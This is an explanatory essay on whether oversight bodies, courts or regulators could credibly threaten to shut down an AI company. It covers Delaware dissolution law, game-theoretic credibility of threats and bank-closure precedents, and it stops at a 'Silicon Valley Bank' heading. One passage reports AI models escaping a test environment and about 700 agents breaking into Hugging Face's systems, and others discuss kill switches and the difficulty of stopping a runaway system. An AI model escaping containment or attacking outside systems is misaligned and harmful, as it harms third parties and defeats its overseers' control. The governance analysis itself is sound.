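# Can an Oversight Body Credibly Threaten to Shut Down a Whole Company?

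## What it means to shut down a company, and who can order it

The law that lets people create companies also provides ways to end them, and shareholders and directors normally decide whether to do so. Some companies also answer to an oversight body, meaning a board, trust, foundation, attorney general, regulator or court that has power over the company but does not manage it. A power to halt a company's whole business or end its legal existence is a company kill switch.

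Two leading AI developers have unusual oversight bodies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects most of its directors. Both companies present these arrangements as safeguards. Suppose one of these bodies concludes that its company must stop training new models and selling existing ones, and it has the legal power to make that happen. Would its members use that power, knowing the consequences? And would the company's managers have believed beforehand that they might? *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes the legal right to intervene from actually intervening. Whether anyone would intervene depends a good deal on what the legal right consists of, who holds it, and what happens to a company's people and property afterwards.

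### Switching off a model and shutting down a company

Most public discussion of AI "kill switches" concerns software. After an Anthropic co-founder told the BBC that such switches may need to become mandatory, AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) examined whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had gone rogue. In *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company has told members of Congress it is building an automated shutdown for its AI systems. Lawmakers want kill switches too, but in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would do, and when using them would be justified.

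A company kill switch covers all of a company's work at once, including unreleased models that its staff are still testing. By contrast, a company that switches off a single model can start another copy or train a replacement. A product recall withdraws one product from customers but leaves the laboratory running, and a new chief executive may or may not change the company's direction.

### The ladder of powers

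Dissolution, the legal ending of a company, is the most severe of several powers that an oversight body may hold. From mildest to most severe, they are:

| Power | What it stops | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a release | One model or product | A safety committee of the board; a product regulator |
| Remove directors | Nothing directly | Shareholders; a trust or foundation with special shares |
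| Veto a transaction | A merger, sale or change of control | Holders of special shares; competition authorities |
| Cap growth | Expansion past a fixed size | Banking supervisors |
| Suspend a licence or market access | Business in one field or territory | Licensing and market regulators |
| Dissolve | The company as a legal person | Board and shareholders together; a court |

OpenAI's overseers already use the mildest power. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company allows its Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board, to halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI experts, nonprofit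 groups and former OpenAI employees, welcomed the testimony but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members serve part-time, has any dedicated staff. The requests may have met no resistance because a delay costs the company some revenue but leaves everything else in place.

The power to remove directors gives an overseer only indirect control over whether a company closes. The OpenAI foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, four of seven directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Trustees who wanted the company closed would have to find people willing to vote for closure, elect them to the board and wait for them to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,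 reads the arrangement as also allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's commercial arm needs the foundation's written approval before it sells material assets or agrees to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a contract term that usually covers mergers and sales of the business. The California attorney general has a weaker right, which is to receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control. An attorney general who objected could use that time to persuade the foundation or prepare a court case.

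Growth caps come from banking. The US Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets at a fixed level from 2018 to 2025, while the bank repaired its controls. For an AI developer, computing power would be a more natural thing to cap than assets.

When a regulator suspends a company's licence, the company still exists but can't lawfully do business. This can close a bank or an airline as effectively as dissolution, and usually faster. The nearest equivalent for general-purpose AI is the EU's power to order a model withdrawn from its market, which it has had since August 2026, as Constantin reported. Such an order would apply to one model in one territory, and the developer could go on training and selling elsewhere.

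### How a Delaware company comes to an end

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines how either could end. The main rules are in *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, part of the state's General Corporation Law.

Voluntary dissolution under section 275 begins when a majority of the whole board resolves that dissolution is advisable and calls a meeting of stockholders. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must then approve it, after which the company files a certificate with Delaware's Secretary of State. Stockholders can bypass the board only if every stockholder entitled to vote consents in writing, which is hardly possible in a listed company. The board may also reserve the right, in its resolution, to abandon the dissolution after the stockholders have approved it.

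The need for two approvals limits a body whose main power is choosing directors. Directors elected by Anthropic's Trust could pass the resolution. But the Trust's shares carry no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and an entity belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on those matters. Under section 275, these terms appear to let the directors elected by the Trust propose dissolution and the co-founders refuse it.

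Charities can be simpler to close. Under section 276, if a corporation has no stock and no voting members, a majority of its governing body can on its own dissolve the corporation. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but a separate company with its own stockholders now runs its business, and dissolving the nonprofit would not dissolve that company.

Section 284 allows a company to be shut down without a vote by anyone inside it. Delaware's attorney general files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, which may revoke the company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. The court can then appoint receivers to wind up the company's affairs. California has a similar law. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation as a rare remedy for organisations whose crimes are severe and continual, and gives the example of Backpage.com,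 which repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Federal authorities seized the website in April 2018, so the company had already stopped operating when the Delaware court revoked its charter that November. It is unclear whether a judge would treat dangerous but lawful AI research as an abuse of corporate powers.

Attorneys general have separate authority over charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. When OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, both attorneys general reviewed the plan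 and pressed for changes, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection only after securing further commitments on safety and governance. Anthropic is not a charity, so this supervision does not extend to it, although section 284 still applies.

### Whose interests directors must serve

Anyone inside a company who votes to close it has fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. That standard is awkward for a director who wants to shut a profitable business because it endangers strangers.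 Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors are held to a different standard. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. A director's informed and disinterested decision satisfies the director's duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

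The Court of Chancery first applied this standard to a change of control in July 2026, in Drakes Landing. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students borrow for their studies, had accepted a rescue loan that could raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better offer. The court dismissed the claim and held that PBC directors do not have the usual duty to seek the best price in a sale of control. The case did not involve closing a company, but its reasoning would probably protect directors who dissolved a PBC on safety grounds after a careful process, as well as directors who studied the same evidence and kept the company open.

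The public has little say in either case. PBC directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries of the stated public benefit, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, cite the limits of the PBC form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a reason for adding a trust with power over the board. Directors of a charity, by contrast, owe their duty to its mission, and attorneys general can enforce that duty. *Not For Private Gain* (2025) relied on that contrast when it urged the attorneys general to stop OpenAI's original plan. The eventual agreement borrows from both models by requiring directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

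### What survives dissolution

Dissolution ends a company's existence as a legal person, but its assets and employees remain. Suppose an AI laboratory loses its charter. Its researchers could go to work for the cloud company that rented it computers and still owns the chips. The model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would still belong to the dissolved laboratory, but a receiver would have to raise money for its creditors and could sell the weights to the cloud company. The same people could soon be training the same model on the same machines for a different employer.

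Delaware's winding-up rules do little to prevent this, and in one respect they encourage it. A dissolved corporation continues for at least three years so that it can settle lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts, though it may not carry on its old business. Creditors come before stockholders and must be paid in full if the assets suffice. Weights would be among a laboratory's most valuable assets. After a forfeiture under section 284, the court can make any "just and equitable" order about the assets. It might order the weights locked away or destroyed, but it must also consider the rights of stockholders and creditors, who would want a sale. A corporation can also revoke its own voluntary dissolution within three years under section 311, in the Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter*.

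The Tuesday scenario is more plausible for an AI company than for, say, a steelmaker because of how the AI industry is structured. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's prospectus. Much of that equipment belongs to other firms, which would need a new tenant if Anthropic closed and would have claims against it in the meantime. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) observed that AI startups are unusually dependent on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies, which helped undo the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023. Exit is the departure of staff, technology or customers to another firm, so that the work outlives the company.

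Exit would be disruptive. Creditors could fight over the model weights for months, some researchers would move to rival firms or leave the field, and customers would have to sign new contracts. If the danger were close, a delay of a few months could be worthwhile, provided that somebody used the time.

### Deterring misconduct and stopping a danger

An oversight body might want a company kill switch to deter misconduct or to stop a danger that has already arisen. A power can serve one purpose and fail at the other. Dissolution could deter misconduct quite well even if the weights survived elsewhere, as long as the decision-makers stood to lose their shares and positions. It would deter them less if they expected the cloud company to hire them on similar terms.

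Dissolution is a poor way to stop something quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The attack came out of internal testing, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. A board resolution and a stockholders' meeting would have come far too late. Someone with access to the machines could have stopped it if they had known what was happening. But a switch that only interrupts a test does managers little harm, so it gives them little reason to be careful beforehand.

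Physical control is also hard to arrange. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could both swiftly and lawfully stop a runaway AI system by cutting its electricity. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper also finds that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Delaware's dissolution rules have a similar gap. They specify whose votes count and which court has jurisdiction, but a receiver takes charge of the property only after someone applies to the court and it appoints one. An oversight body that wanted to end a danger by dissolving a company would need people ready to secure the weights and the machines before a receiver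 was appointed.

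## When a threat to shut down a company is believable

A company's managers may know exactly who could vote to close it and still doubt that those people ever would. Their doubt can rest on a simple argument:

1. The threat of a shutdown restrains a company only if the company expects that the oversight body may carry it out.
2. The oversight body will carry it out only if, when the time comes, it prefers doing so to relenting.
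3. By the time anyone needs the power, using it costs the oversight body more than relenting does.
4. The oversight body cannot bind itself beforehand to act against its later preference.

If all this is true, the threat restrains no one. The power would also be of little use against a danger that had already arisen, because the oversight body would rather tolerate the danger than close the company.

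The argument can be right about one company and wrong about another. Its claim about costs can be tested against companies that overseers closed, companies that they spared, and the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023. Its claim that overseers cannot bind themselves depends on what laws, charters and contracts allow. The reasoning also has a gap, because a company may not know what its overseer would prefer. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, helps show how much each of these points matters.

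### A game with two moves

Suppose an oversight body orders its company to stop training a model the body considers dangerous. The company can comply or defy the order. If it defies the order, the oversight body can shut the company down or relent. The table gives each side's gains and losses relative to the outcome if the company complies. K is what the oversight body, and those it answers to, lose by carrying out the shutdown.

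| What happens | Company | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| The company complies | 0 | 0 |
| The company defies and the overseer relents | +8 | −30 |
| The company defies and the overseer shuts it down | −100 | −K |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. If K is 10, an overseer facing defiance loses 10 by shutting down the company and 30 by relenting, so it shuts the company down. The managers can predict this and would lose 100 by defying, so they comply. If K is 60, the overseer loses less by relenting. The managers can predict this too, and they defy because they expect to gain 8.

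The figures are invented, and the outcome changes when K passes 30. Once the company's managers are sure that the overseer will relent, raising the company's possible loss from 100 to 1,000 would not change their decision. A larger loss could even make matters worse, if whatever made the shutdown hurt the company more also made it hurt the overseer more.

Whether the overseer would carry out its threat depends as much on the 30 it would lose by relenting as on K. That 30 is an expected loss, such as a 10% chance of losing 300. If new evidence halved that chance, the overseer would relent at any K above 15. If instead half the danger would survive a shutdown because the staff took their work to another firm, the overseer would lose K plus 15 by acting and 30 by relenting, so again it would act only if K were below 15.

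### Empty threats

When K is 60, the game has another solution that looks stable at first. The overseer threatens to shut down the company if the managers defy it, and the managers believe the threat and comply. They have no reason to defy the overseer, because they think they would lose 100. The overseer has no reason to withdraw the threat, because it never has to carry it out. Since each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

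The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, now called subgame perfection. Each side's plan must be its best choice from every point in the game, including points the players never reach if everyone follows the plans. Selten recalled in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that the purpose was to exclude plans that call for irrational behaviour in those unreached parts. The overseer's vow fails the test because, after an act of defiance, the overseer would lose 60 by keeping the vow and 30 by breaking it. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared with Nash and John Harsanyi, Mäler described such threats as empty because carrying them out is not in the player's interest.

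An empty threat can go undetected for years. A company that has always obeyed its overseer may fear a shutdown, or it may never have badly wanted anything the overseer opposed, so its obedience alone doesn't show that it believes the threat.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, drew a related distinction before Selten. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) separates threats to do what one would do anyway from threats to do what one would have no incentive to do. An overseer whose K is 10 makes the first kind of threat and only has to make its preferences known. An overseer whose K is 60 needs a commitment, which means changing its own incentives, or giving up its freedom to choose, in a way the company can see. It might stake its reputation on acting, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay or standing depends on carrying out the threat and who bears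 none of the further costs.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the other side unsure of what would be rational, and appearing irrational. Company directors can hardly use apparent irrationality, because even the lenient standard for public benefit corporations does not protect an irrational decision. Binding oneself and putting up forfeits are more promising, but they depend on legal devices with their own problems.

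Commitments also tend to weaken when they have to be carried out. Once a company has defied the order, both sides would prefer to avoid the shutdown. Schelling observes that they will then look for a way out together, and that a vague trigger gives them one. Suppose a charter requires the board to act on an "unacceptable risk". The managers can argue that the risk is serious but acceptable, and a board with a high K will want to be persuaded. A trigger that leaves less to judgment makes the threat more convincing, but it will sometimes require a shutdown that nobody wants.

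A company can also carry out the forbidden act before the overseer makes a threat, which Schelling considers the best defence against one. A threat can't deter a company from training a model it has already trained. An overseer who learns of the training late can only try to deter what the company does next.

### Time inconsistency

An overseer can fall into this trap without making any mistake. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there. If people were certain that it would never pay for dams and levees, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Refusing protection is time-inconsistent, meaning it is the best policy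 to announce beforehand but no longer the best to carry out once the houses are built.

Kydland and Prescott describe the problem using two periods. People act in the first period partly on the basis of the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to decide takes those actions as given, and so ignores how expectations of the policy affected them. Unless that effect is zero or makes no difference to the policymaker's goals, deciding case by case produces a worse result than the best fixed rule.

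In the shutdown game with K at 60, that effect alone determines whether the managers comply. If the overseer is free to decide after the company has moved, the managers will defy it, and it will relent and lose 30. If the managers knew that it would follow a fixed rule and shut down any company that defied it, they would comply, and the overseer would lose nothing.

Patents show that governments sometimes keep to such a rule. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that policy would have less reason to invent, so debate centres on how long a patent should last. Kydland and Prescott found the same pattern in monetary policy. In their model, a central bank that always does what seems best at the time ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment than one obliged to keep prices stable. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004)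 presents the problem as affecting many kinds of policy.

These results hold even when officials are strong and well informed. Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers agreed on their goals and knew what their policies would do. So appointing wiser trustees to oversee an AI company would not solve the problem by itself. Wise trustees with a K of 60 would still see that they ought to relent, and the managers would know it. Trustees who cared more about the danger might act, because they would lose more than 30 by relenting.

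The flood plain example also suggests why K might rise over time. Lenders and customers who expect the company to be spared have little reason to limit their dealings with it. A law against building on the plain would avoid the problem, because officials would enforce it before there were any houses to protect.

### When the company is unsure

So far the managers have known K exactly. Real managers would have to estimate it. Let q be the probability, in their judgment, that the overseer will shut the company if they defy. Defiance then brings a gain of 8 with probability 1 − q and a loss of 100 with probability q. The managers comply if

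100q > 8(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 8/108, or about 7.4%. A company that expected its overseer to relent nine times out of ten would still comply.

Schelling showed that, in general, the probability of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X) to deter defiance, where X is the loss from punishment divided by the gain from successful defiance. In this example X is 12.5. A large penalty therefore helps when there is some real chance that the overseer will impose it, but is useless when that chance is zero.

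The formula gives a much higher threshold for a company in a race. If the managers believe that they must not let a rival get ahead, successful defiance might be worth 200 to them. They would then comply only if 100q were greater than 200(1 − q), so q would have to be above about 67%. The managers would have to know that the overseer was that likely to act.

Complying with an order may itself ruin a company. Suppose obeying would cost the company 90, because it would lose most of its customers to competitors. Being shut down for defying the order would cost 100, only 10 more than obeying. Defying the order and staying open would still bring a gain of 8, which is 98 better than obeying. The managers would comply only if they put the probability of a shutdown above 98/108, or about 91%. An overseer therefore has the least leverage when obeying its order would nearly destroy the company anyway.

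The managers may be unsure whether the overseer will act simply because they don't know how it weighs the costs. Suppose they think K could be anything from 20 to 80, with every value equally likely. The average is 50, and the overseer will act only if K is below 30, so it will probably relent. But the one-in-six chance (about 17%) that it will act is enough to deter the company that stands to gain 8, though far too small to deter the one that stands to gain 200. This kind of deterrence is fragile, because the managers learn something about K each time the overseer backs down.

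Saying "we may shut you down" adds little credibility. Schelling points out that someone who threatens only that he *may* act admits that he has kept the choice for himself, so the other side will ask what he would choose. Schelling's alternative is a threat that leaves something to chance, where the final result is partly outside the threatener's control.

One of his examples is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. A threat to crash on purpose would be hard to believe, because the driver would die too. But a speeding car may crash whether or not the driver wants it to, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by complying.

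An attorney general might create a similar risk by asking a court to revoke a company's charter. A judge would then decide the case, and customers or lenders might leave before the judgment. Suppose that filing creates a 10% chance of closure and that K is 60. If the company holds out, the attorney general can expect to lose 33 by filing (10% of 60 plus 90% of 30), compared with 30 by relenting. Filing therefore adds only 3 to the expected loss, whereas closing the company for certain would add 30. A modest chance that the company will back down during the case could make the risk worth taking. The 10% chance of closure is also above the 7.4% needed to deter the company with 8 to gain.

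The driver and the hitchhiker are both in danger until the gun goes out of the window. A court case is also dangerous until it ends, because it might frighten off customers and bring down a company that was about to comply. The risk of a shutdown also has to be large to sway a company in a race. At a 67% risk, filing would leave the attorney general about 20 worse off than relenting, which is most of the loss from a certain shutdown.

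### Reputation

An overseer might shut a company at a loss to frighten others. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the insurer will handle future accidents and must protect its reputation for going to court. Similarly, a union that bargains with many employers can stake its reputation on a strike, but an employer that deals with no other union can't do the same.

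Game theorists had trouble explaining this, even though it seems obvious. Selten imagined a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain can fight with a price war or share the market, and in any single town sharing is cheaper. The chain has no reason to fight in the last town, because no later competitor is watching. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the second-to-last town can't affect the last one, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and every competitor opens a shop. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because few people would expect a real chain to behave this way.

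In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting. A weak chain can then profit by imitating a strong one, because sharing even one market would reveal that it is weak, and every later competitor would enter. So it fights early challengers at a loss, and competitors who expect this stay away.

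Let b be the probability of a fight at which a single competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. It corresponds to the threshold for q in the shutdown game. With n encounters left, a competitor stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain is strong is greater than bⁿ. The table applies this rule to an example from Kreps and Wilson, where b is 1/2, and to the company in a race, where b is 2/3.

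| Encounters left | Chance of strength needed when b = 1/2 | Chance needed when b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

The rule assumes that deterring one challenge is worth more to the chain than one fight costs. If deterrence is worth less, competitors still stay away early in a long series, but what happens near the end is more complicated.

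Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, competitors suspect that the established firm may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. The firm may still have to fight a few times to earn its reputation. In one of the paper's calculations, competitors can earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what they would make from entering unopposed, and they initially think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm always fights. If the firm does fight every time, at most four competitors will ever test it.

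A regulator that supervises thousands of firms is in much the same position as the chain store. Closing one bank or restaurant may do the regulator more harm than relenting would, but if it relents, it can expect more defiance from the other firms watching. It therefore has a reason to carry out the threat even when K is above 30, and the firms have grounds to believe that it will.

A board that can dissolve its only company is always in the first row of the table. After it has used the power, it has no company left to deter, so it gains nothing in later encounters to offset K. The managers will comply only if they think it likely enough that this board would prefer a shutdown in this case. A 7.4% chance is enough for the company with 8 to gain, but the company in a race requires a 67% chance, and the board can't lower that threshold by pointing to future cases.

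How often the overseer can still use its power matters more than how many companies it oversees. Kreps and Wilson found that their result is the same if the chain faces one competitor many times instead of many competitors once each. A board could therefore build a reputation for firmness over smaller matters, such as delaying the release of a model. But Milgrom and Roberts expect reputations to form when people deal with each other repeatedly in related circumstances, and a delay is very different from dissolution. A board with a K of 60 could delay ten releases and still never close the company. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are evidence of how it would treat a third release, but little evidence of whether the foundation would close the business.

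Even a national AI regulator might struggle to build a reputation for closing companies, because only a few firms develop the most advanced models and years could pass between cases. Kreps and Wilson show that reputation stops deterring challengers if the chain cares too little about its next encounter. For example, if deterring one challenge is worth 1.5 times what the chain loses in a fight, a chain that values the next encounter at less than 40% of the present one gives way to the first challenger. An official who expects to leave office before the next case may well be that impatient.

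The company might have a reputation of its own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single competitor that faces the chain repeatedly and might itself be strong, meaning it would enter even if certain of a fight. Each side then has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other gives in first, and both can lose money for a long time. A regulator facing an AI company known for never backing down could end up in a similar contest, and the company's managers might keep fighting partly to discourage later orders.

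Schelling suggested breaking a large threat into small ones. A donor government is unlikely to cut off all aid to a country over one misuse of funds, and the recipient knows it. The donor could more believably threaten a small cut for each small misuse. The first few cuts do the donor little harm and give the recipient reason to expect more. An overseer could do something similar with fines or limits on computing power. Unlike a shutdown, though, a small penalty may leave the danger in place. The overseer then still loses 30, on top of what it loses by imposing the penalty, so the penalty is worthwhile only if there is a prospect of later encounters. A company can also defy the overseer in small steps, none serious enough to justify a drastic response.

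### When relenting is the right decision

A threat may be unbelievable because the overseer would be wrong to carry it out. In the flood plain example, the government protects the houses because that is best once people live in them. If closing an AI company would do the public 60 units of harm and prevent an expected 30, a public-spirited overseer should relent, and managers who predict this are relying on its good judgment.

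A threat to shut down a company is credible if the overseer would prefer to carry it out, even if doing so would be wrong. The overseer's preference may be wrong because a shutdown may harm the overseer much more or much less than it harms the public. Suppose that a shutdown would again prevent a loss of 30 and the public would lose only 20 from it, but the trustees would face lawsuits and damaged careers that matter to them as much as a loss of 60. They would relent when they should act. If the public would instead lose 60 and the trustees only 10, the threat would be credible, but carrying it out would leave the public 30 worse off than relenting.

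A rule can still be worth adopting even if it will sometimes require the wrong decision. Suppose that K is 60 for both the overseer and the public, and that the overseer has bound itself to shut down any company that defies it. Most companies would comply, but some might defy it anyway because they misunderstood the order or were too far along to stop. Schelling includes this risk of failure in his calculations. If a company defies the binding threat with probability P, the expected loss is 60P. Without the threat, the company defies the overseer and the loss is 30. The rule therefore does better as long as P is below one half, even though each shutdown it leads to is a mistake on its own.

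A threat that carries only a small chance of closure does less harm if it fails. An 8% chance is just enough to deter the company with 8 to gain, and it reduces the average loss from a failed threat from 60 to 32.4. The threat is worth making unless the company is more than about 93% likely to defy it. A threat this small would not deter a company in a race, so the overseer would have to consider one far more dangerous to everybody.

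These calculations assume that the overseer is right about the danger. If it has overestimated the risk, a binding rule could force it to close a company that should have stayed open, or to scare one into abandoning useful work. Discretion allows an overseer to correct such errors, but it also lets managers talk it out of a justified shutdown. Reducing what the public loses in a shutdown would make the threat easier to believe and to defend. Shielding the trustees from lawsuits and blame would also make the threat more believable, but it would not make a shutdown less harmful to the public.

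## Companies that were shut down, and what made it possible

US banking authorities regularly close banks, and they have found ways to reduce what the public loses when they do. FRED's *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas* (2026), a table from a Federal Reserve data service, lists about 3,500 bank failures between 1934 and early 2026. In these cases the overseers preferred closure to relenting, or the law gave them little choice. Overseers have also brought down an international bank, one of the world's largest accounting firms and a chain of colleges, though not always by ordering them to close. Only some of the reasons these closures were possible would apply to a profitable AI company.

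### Closing a bank over a weekend

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is a US government agency that insures bank deposits and winds up banks that fail. When a bank gets into serious trouble, the FDIC looks for a healthier bank to take it over. Bids usually arrive about a week before the planned closure. On the day of the closure, often a Friday, the authority that chartered the bank revokes its charter and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The buyer takes over the deposits and whatever loans it has agreed to take. The FDIC then sells what is left and pays creditors, which can take years. Revoking the charter is a standard part of closing a failed bank, though courts hardly ever revoke an ordinary company's charter.

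Authorities used this procedure to close 489 banks between 2008 and 2013, according to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 financial crisis. The banks held $686 billion in assets, and their failures cost the FDIC about $73 billion. Buyers took over 463 of them. For the other 26, the FDIC paid insured depositors itself or moved their accounts to a temporary bank.

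Closing these banks destroyed little value, because they had already lost most of it. Excluding Washington Mutual, by far the largest, their capital averaged less than 2% of their assets, so shareholders had almost nothing left. Owners in that position have reason to gamble, because they keep any winnings and the FDIC, which insures the deposits, pays if the gamble fails. The FDIC could easily lose more by leaving such a bank open than by closing it. The law also generally requires the authorities to close a bank within 90 days of its capital falling below a critical level.

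A ready buyer makes closure cheaper still. The FDIC sold 304 of the banks under agreements to share some of the later losses with the buyer. It estimated at the time that these sales would cost $42 billion less than paying off depositors and liquidating the assets itself. Most customers kept using their accounts at a bank with a different name.

An overseer without money may delay closing a failed company even when waiting raises the eventual cost to the public. During the 1980s, a federal agency separate from the FDIC insured thrifts, which are savings banks that mainly make home loans. The agency was short of funds and slow to close failed thrifts. Between 1980 and 1994, losses on failed thrifts were about 25% of their assets, compared with about 13% for failed banks handled by the FDIC. The FDIC attributes part of the thrift losses to late closures and lack of money.

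The FDIC's insurance fund also ran short after 2008, but bank closures continued. The fund fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, according to the FDIC's *Overview* of the crisis. Another 157 banks failed in 2010. The FDIC could charge the surviving banks to refill the fund, and its loss-sharing sales needed less cash up front. So how hard it is to carry out a shutdown depends partly on whether the overseer can pay for it at the time, even if someone else eventually bears the loss.

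Bank closures have since become rare and mostly small. *FDIC reports fourth bank failure this year, second in July* (Dodd Frank Update, 2026) records four in the United States in 2026 up to 21 July, at a combined cost of about $124 million. Closing a small local bank is weak evidence of what the authorities would do with a large one.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was the largest bank failure in the FDIC's history. It had $307 billion in assets when its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed it on the evening of 25 September 2008. The FDIC immediately sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion, and customers could use their branches as normal the next morning. According to the FDIC's *JPMorgan Chase Acquires Banking Operations of Washington Mutual* (2008), neither depositors nor the insurance fund lost anything. JPMorgan did not take on the claims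 of shareholders and bondholders, who had to recover what they could from the receivership.

The regulator closed Washington Mutual in one evening, but it had known about the bank's weaknesses for years. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) counted 545 findings that examiners had sent the bank since 2003. Many concerned careless home lending, and the bank left many of the problems uncorrected. Examiners still rated it "fundamentally sound" every year from 2001 to 2007. The regulator did not act on the bank's financial safety until 2008, and then only informally. It lowered the bank's rating to the level for unsafe practices seven days before closing it.

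A bank run finally forced Washington Mutual's closure. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, customers withdrew a net $16.7 billion in eight days. The bank still counted as well capitalised by the official measure of capital, so the 90-day deadline never applied, and without the run the regulator might have waited longer.

Washington Mutual's fees may have contributed to the delay. The bank paid 12% to 15% of the fees that funded the Office of Thrift Supervision, so the agency would have lost an unusually large part of its income if the bank had closed or switched to another regulator. The agency acted only when the bank was about to fail anyway, though this doesn't prove that the fees made its examiners lenient.

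The FDIC depended much less on Washington Mutual, which paid it only $51 million in insurance premiums between 2003 and 2008. In 2008 the FDIC argued for a lower rating, but it needed the main regulator's permission to examine the bank's records and met resistance. It also had its own enforcement powers but did not use them because of the procedural steps involved. An independent second overseer therefore made little difference while the main regulator controlled access to the evidence.

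Washington Mutual's managers had little reason to fear closure during those years. The authorities had closed thousands of banks, but never one so large, and the bank's own regulator kept rating it as sound. The authorities' reputation for closing failed banks did not make the regulator's milder demands convincing.

### Silicon Valley Bank

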